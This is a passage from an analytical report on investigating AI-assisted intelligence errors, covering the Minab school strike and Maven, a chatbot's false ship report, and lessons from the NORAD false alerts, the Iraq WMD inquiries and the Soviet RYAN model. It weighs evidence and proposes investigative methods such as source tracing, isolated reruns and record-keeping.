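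In March, sources who had heard the inquiry's preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. Military Times reported that House Democrats asked whether a person had verified the target. That question applies whether or not the coordinates came from AI.

On 18 March, Albergotti reported in Semafor that people were to blame. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, so they may not have known exactly how staff handled this target. But their view fits the well-supported fact that the military had for years listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, so no AI tool had to find or identify it.

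The June article in the Los Angeles Times reported that the old label survived an analyst's 2019 remark because the remark was stored in software with no link to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database. According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

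The New York Times found that targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. That would date the images to about early 2019, but commercial images show a wall between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The military's images may have been older than reported or less clear, or someone may have looked at them and missed the signs of a school. Investigators could find out by opening the image in the target file.

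It is also unclear whether anyone warned the commanders. According to the Bloomberg article, the 2019 remark never reached them. But *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites CNN as reporting that the command ignored a warning that its intelligence was badly out of date. Both accounts could be true if the warning concerned old data in general and the remark concerned this building. If commanders did ignore a warning, the software would be a less important part of the explanation.

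#### What Bloomberg reported about Maven

Bloomberg's September investigation again included AI in the explanation for the strike. Officials directly involved in the inquiry described small failures that added up. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts they had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes.

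Maven combines more than 150 data inputs for the people who choose targets and direct operations. Staff entered the Minab site with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. They couldn't explain where that expectation came from. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

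According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The Los Angeles Times describes the site entering the system and later emerging as a recommendation, but does not specify whether software or a person moved it up the list. If Maven ranked the targets, it helped to put the school among the first ones, but if planners ranked them on a Maven screen, the software may only have displayed their choice. The system's logs should show whether Maven or the planners did the ranking.

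Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also removed some of the other safeguards when he cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the site, though such reviews had become routine. An optional process called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

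The investigators probably know much more. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the inquiry began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted the findings in April.

#### Grading AI's influence on the strike

The targeting process almost certainly involved AI. Several newsrooms reported its use, and Particle.news quotes Central Command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, as acknowledging "a variety of advanced AI tools". But there is no published evidence that AI contributed to the judgement that the building was military. That judgement came from a database entry that people had made years earlier and failed to correct.

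AI could still have contributed to a second judgement, that the site was ready to strike without another check. Bloomberg's sources support this, and they were closer to the evidence than most. They said that some personnel expected Maven to catch old data, but they did not say that anyone skipped a check on the Minab site for that reason. A message in which a targeting officer said that Maven would have flagged any problem with the site would be very strong evidence. Without evidence like that, the finding that AI contributed deserves only moderate confidence.

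It is harder to tell whether AI was decisive. The obvious comparison is with Central Command's procedure before Maven, in which staff worked more slowly from the same database and had not corrected the error. Suppose that after someone looked at the site in 2019, there were three later reviews, and the database stayed wrong all four times. The rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from so few trials, adds one success and one failure to the record. It gives (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about a one in six chance that another such review would have corrected the entry.

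That figure is probably too low for a careful check just before a strike, because the checkers would know that lives depended on the answer. The school also operated openly, and a recent commercial image would have shown it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. His criticism is about duty, but it also suggests that a proper check would have been feasible.

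AI might instead have been decisive by increasing the number of targets. Without Maven, Central Command might have prepared fewer targets for the first day and left Minab for later, when someone could have looked at it again. But the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the command's list, so the site might have been an early target even in a smaller campaign. Investigators could look for a target list drawn up by hand before Maven came into use. If that list already had Minab as a first-day target, this explanation would be much weaker. It would be stronger if records showed that planners dropped a scheduled vetting session because there were too many targets.

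### Different errors, different checks

The senators' letter treats both events as cases of AI targeting platforms producing false outputs because of "outdated input data or outright hallucination". That description fits the ship report, because the false claim appeared when a chatbot interpreted the evidence. The false claim about the school, however, was years old before the software processed it, and people dispute whether the error went uncaught because of AI's speed and volume or because of misplaced trust in it.

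Rules that make analysts cite their use of AI would have helped with the ship report but not with the school strike. A reviewer who traced the ship report's main claim to its origin would have found a chatbot's answer and could then have asked for the manifest. The Minab target traced back to an entry in the military's official database, where a reviewer might well have stopped. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to check how old the entry was and compare it with a recent image.

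Investigators also need different records for the two cases. For the ship, the important ones are the prompt, the output and the analyst's edits. For the school, they are the history of the database entry, the time each person spent on the target file, and any instructions that told staff what Maven would and would not check.

Both kinds of error could affect a decision to bomb a suspected enrichment plant. A chatbot might mistake pumps for centrifuge equipment, or a database might still list a plant that had closed years earlier. The database error could reach the president without any AI involved.

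Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes suggest that Maven lacked a check that some of its users thought it had, but they do not prove that the earlier software was at fault. American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence, partly because that would discourage repairs.

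Investigators could run the new functions on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February. If the software flagged the school, that would suggest that a similar check could have prevented the strike. They should also run them on a random sample of the other targets from the first day, because one known error among more than 1,000 targets is little evidence of how many others had old labels. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figure for how many they had missed. Central Command needs that figure before its staff rely on the software to find old data, as some of them did before the strike.

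## What earlier inquiries could and could not establish

Secrecy makes it hard to judge how well anyone has investigated the false ship report or the school strike. Older investigations are easier because governments have since released many of the records. The investigations cover false missile warnings in the United States in 1979 and 1980, the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and Operation RYAN, a Soviet programme that watched for signs of a Western nuclear attack. None of these cases involved machine learning, the tools were simpler, and some investigators had very good access, so the questions the investigators left open will probably be hard for investigators of AI too.

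### False missile warnings at NORAD

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. A second call put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), from the National Security Archive, a private research group that publishes declassified documents, quotes this account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA. Ten fighters took off that night, and so did the aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war, but the president was not on board.

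The false attack came from software that simulated a Soviet strike to test NORAD's computers. Nobody could explain how the simulation had reached the live displays, which is why the archive describes newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape as a distortion. NORAD set up a review board similar to those that investigate air crashes. Hartinger (1980), who led NORAD, wrote after four months of tests that the board could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

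NORAD fixed the problem without knowing the answer. It stopped testing software on the live system and built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It had asked for a separate test computer before the incident but could not get the money.

The next false warnings were easier to trace. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But NORAD had detected no launches, and the Pentagon's display later showed a different attack from the one shown at Strategic Air Command.

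In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater describe how engineers found what caused the false warning of 3 June. NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration, and the false warning came back on 6 June. The engineers traced it to a chip in a device that assembled messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to 2s.

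A Pentagon task force had singled out the 46-cent chip by 14 June, eleven days after the first alert, and the senators reported in October. But in July, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests. The archive points out that this conflicts with the Senate account, but suggests that only the later attempts may have failed, which would not be surprising for an intermittent fault. If a fault appears at random once every three days on average, a one-day test will miss it about 72 per cent of the time, and a ten-day test about 4 per cent. A chip that only inserted 2s would also not explain Brown's report that a Pentagon display showed 6 missiles on 6 June.

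The investigators also lacked a history of similar faults. NORAD believed its equipment sent out two or three false messages a year, but it had kept no record of them before June 1980.

A hardware fault like this is easier to trace than a judgement because engineers know what the correct output should have been. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles, so any number other than zero was wrong. Engineers could compare each part's input with its output until they found where the number changed. When an analyst reads a week of reporting and writes that an attack is "likely", there is no correct answer to compare that judgement with. Several people could reach different conclusions from the same reports without any of them making a clear mistake.

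Even in the NORAD case, one human decision was harder to explain than the chip failure. Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. Hart and Goldwater say the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also set off routine precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. Hart and Goldwater treat the take-off as one of those precautions, but more than thirty years later the National Security Archive called the reasons for it mysterious.

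Later accounts disagree about the night of Brzezinski's telephone call. Gates places it in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. Notes written at the time are more reliable for details like this. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), dated 6 June, records that that afternoon's false data were "almost identical" to those of 3 June and that some bomber crews had started their engines.

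### Iraq's supposed weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and already had biological weapons. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded in March 2003, and a long search found neither. The inquiries that followed therefore knew the right answer, an advantage that investigators of secret weapons programmes seldom have.

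President Bush appointed a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. The WMD Commission (2005) worked for a year, reviewed thousands of documents and interviewed hundreds of people. Its best-known finding, in the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, is that an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball was the main source for the claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile factories, and that he had made it up.

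A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency did not try to check whether he was reliable, because its staff saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought checking was the analysts' job. The commission could trace how successive documents stated the claim with increasing certainty.

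| Date | Document or speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has made biological agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director George Tenet, to senators | "We know" that Iraq can make agents in mobile units |
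| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons |

The analysts did receive some new evidence during those 22 months. Three other people each provided one report that seemed to confirm Curveball's story. One of them retracted the report after the invasion. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned colleagues in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the warning, and he relied on the same man in his speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

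The President's Daily Brief had similar faults. The WMD Commission found that the Brief's articles attributed information to several sources without making clear that it rested very heavily on one, and that some titles were more alarming than the text. Frequent reports on the same subject also made the evidence look stronger than it was. However, the commission saw only a limited selection of the articles.

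The error about nuclear weapons was different because it did not come from a single liar. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought they were for centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts treated Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, so they counted evidence against their theory as support for it. The commission found this mistake by comparing what the analysts knew with what they wrote, without needing to question a source.

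Britain held two major inquiries into the intelligence and its use. *The Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Lord Butler, 2004) took a little over five months. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry (2016), which covered the whole war, took seven years and produced 2.6 million words, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016).

Butler could draw on checks that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, made after the invasion. The minister Symons (2004) told Parliament that these checks cast doubt on a high proportion of MI6's human sources and their reports. The doubtful material included the line of reporting behind the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The Iraq Inquiry adds that MI6 interviewed one supposed source after the war, and he denied having provided the information in two of its reports. MI6 had withdrawn both reports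 in July 2003.

The Butler committee also traced caveats that disappeared when the government drew on Joint Intelligence Committee assessments for its September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. The Independent quotes Butler's finding that "warnings were lost" about how little intelligence lay behind some of the judgements. Officials had also kept an important report from the government experts best able to judge it, in order to protect its source. The Iraq Inquiry quotes Butler's conclusion that this was wrong.

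These findings do not establish whether better intelligence would have prevented the war. The American commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. As the Arms Control Association noted, it did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence, so it could explain why the president received a bad estimate but not how much the estimate influenced him.

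The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, went further and examined the decision to go to war. It found that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified". It also described another motive, Prime Minister Tony Blair's determination to stand alongside the United States, which it said left Britain with a "stark choice" in March 2003. But it did not settle whether Blair would have stayed out of the war if the caveats had been kept.

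Even if Blair had made up his mind for other reasons, the intelligence could still have been decisive. He needed the support of his cabinet and Parliament, and some of their members may have voted for war because of the dossier. An investigator would have to ask the but-for question about them as well as about the prime minister. The Tony Blair Institute published Blair's reply to the report, in which he says that he acted in good faith and that nobody falsified the intelligence. Both claims could be true whether or not the intelligence changed his decision.

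### Operation RYAN

RYAN is the closest of these cases to AI-enriched intelligence, because it included a computer model whose results went to leaders who controlled nuclear weapons. In 1981, Soviet intelligence services began a worldwide search for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, told its officers abroad to look for these signs, and such an instruction tends to produce alarming reports, much as a one-sided prompt to an AI model does.

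Most of what the public knows about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data.

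The model gave American power a fixed value of 100 and scored Soviet power against it. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike with a score of 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45, and the experts regarded 40 as a critical threshold. The Politburo, the small group that ruled the country, reportedly received monthly reports based on the model.

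In November 1983 the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert in response. American analysts argued for years about whether Soviet leaders had really feared an attack. Two official estimates in 1984 said that they had not, and described Soviet statements about the danger of war as propaganda.

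In a year-long review, the advisory board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Its criticism of the 1984 estimates was well supported, because it could compare their confident wording with the evidence that analysts had at the time. It also reported an FBI finding that American agencies had given some double agents material that could be read as a sign of plans for a first strike. The United States may therefore have added to the fears that its analysts were dismissing.

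The board was much less certain about the Soviet side. It thought the leaders' fear was real and called them "highly dependent" on the model, but also wrote that the extent of the model's influence on the Politburo's thinking "is not clear". It found no evidence that the Politburo had based any contingency plans on the model. It suspected that a scientific-looking score would have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. That is plausible, but their training does not show what they actually believed.

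Nobody on the American side could rerun the model, because the board did not have the model's individual data items. The nearest substitute, a set of American simulations that approximated the model, suggested that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. This helps explain the low scores, but it cannot show what the KGB's reports said or whether anyone in the Politburo believed them.

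*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (National Security Archive, 2015) describes a 12-year fight for the review's release. The US government released it in October 2015 but withheld some passages. One sentence contains the claim that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but the words before it are blacked out, so readers can't tell who made the claim or how much the board trusted it.

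Historians still disagree about whether the war scare was genuine. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study (1997), concluded that calling it genuine was closer to the truth than calling it propaganda. Colom (2018), in *Cuando la realidad supera la ficción*, argues that Moscow prepared to strike first. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disputes that the exercise nearly led to war. The National Security Archive responds that Soviet leaders were both bluffing and afraid, but acknowledges that some historians call the field an "echo chamber" that relies on the same scanty evidence. For years, much of the Soviet evidence came from one KGB defector, Oleg Gordievsky, though the Archive (2018) has published documents that support his description of RYAN.

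This dispute is mostly about whether Soviet leaders were afraid. Settling it would not show what the computer model contributed, because Soviet leaders had other reasons for fear. By Soviet calculations, new American missiles in Europe would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. Even without the model, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov could have warned, as he did just after Able Archer, that NATO's exercises were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish" from preparations for a real attack.

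On the three-grade scale used for AI, the model was present. It probably contributed to the KGB's own judgements too, since *A Cold War Conundrum* describes a 1981 KGB estimate, made with a computer program, that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. No good public evidence shows that the model was decisive for anything the Politburo did. Minutes in which a Politburo member cited the score of 45 as a reason for an alert would be smoking-gun evidence in process tracing, but no such minutes are public.

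### Which methods work for AI

Tracing each claim back to its origin, as investigators did to expose Curveball, should work well for AI-enriched intelligence. An investigator can find that three agencies' reports came from one model, just as the commission found that almost 100 reports came from one man. Investigators can also compare successive versions to see where a caveat disappeared. In the Iraq case, though, each change of wording left a dated document, whereas a chain of language models leaves none unless software saves the intermediate text.

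Investigators can also rerun an AI tool to try to reproduce a fault, but they should use an isolated copy, so that a false summary cannot reach analysts who might mistake it for a new one. NORAD tried to reproduce its fault on equipment that was still connected to the other command posts, and the test on 6 June sent bomber crews back to their aircraft.

A language model that drops a caveat may be harder to repair, however. NORAD could replace the chip and change the format of its test messages. The model has no broken part to replace, because the same calculations also produce its good summaries. The agency can change the instructions, retrain the model or stop using it for that task, but it then has to test the whole tool again.

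The Iraq inquiries also showed the need to withdraw bad material, and that lesson applies to AI. The fabricator's report stayed in use because it remained in the files after the warning about him. If an agency discovers that one version of a model miscounts sources, it has to find and correct every report that relied on that version. That may be harder than recalling one informant's reports, since an analyst may have used the model without citing it. The record-keeping rules adopted after the Iraq failure would help only in part.

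Questioning the source works much less well when the source is a language model. When MI6 interviewed the supposed source, his denial was new evidence, even though he might have had reasons to lie. A language model can only generate a new answer, so investigators have to question the analyst, the developers, and any human sources behind the documents the model used.

They can still adapt the checks that the Defense Intelligence Agency failed to make on Curveball. An intelligence officer vetting a human source asks whether the person had access to the information, has been reliable in the past, and is free from hostile control. For a model, the corresponding evidence is the list of documents it retrieved, its test results, and a search for planted instructions or other tampering. Asking about a source's motives has no good equivalent for a model.

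The Chilcot inquiry began in 2009, six years after the invasion of Iraq, and its members could still read the original assessments and question the people who wrote them. The prompts and model used for an AI-enriched report would probably be gone after six years.

Inquiries into Iraq and RYAN had little direct evidence of what leaders were thinking as they weighed the intelligence. AI could make this part of an investigation easier. If a president questions a chatbot before a decision and the government saves the conversation, investigators will have the exact wording and time of each question. They might see, for example, that the president asked how to carry out a strike before asking whether the intelligence was sound. That would suggest the president had already decided, though it could also mean that a careful leader was planning for either answer.
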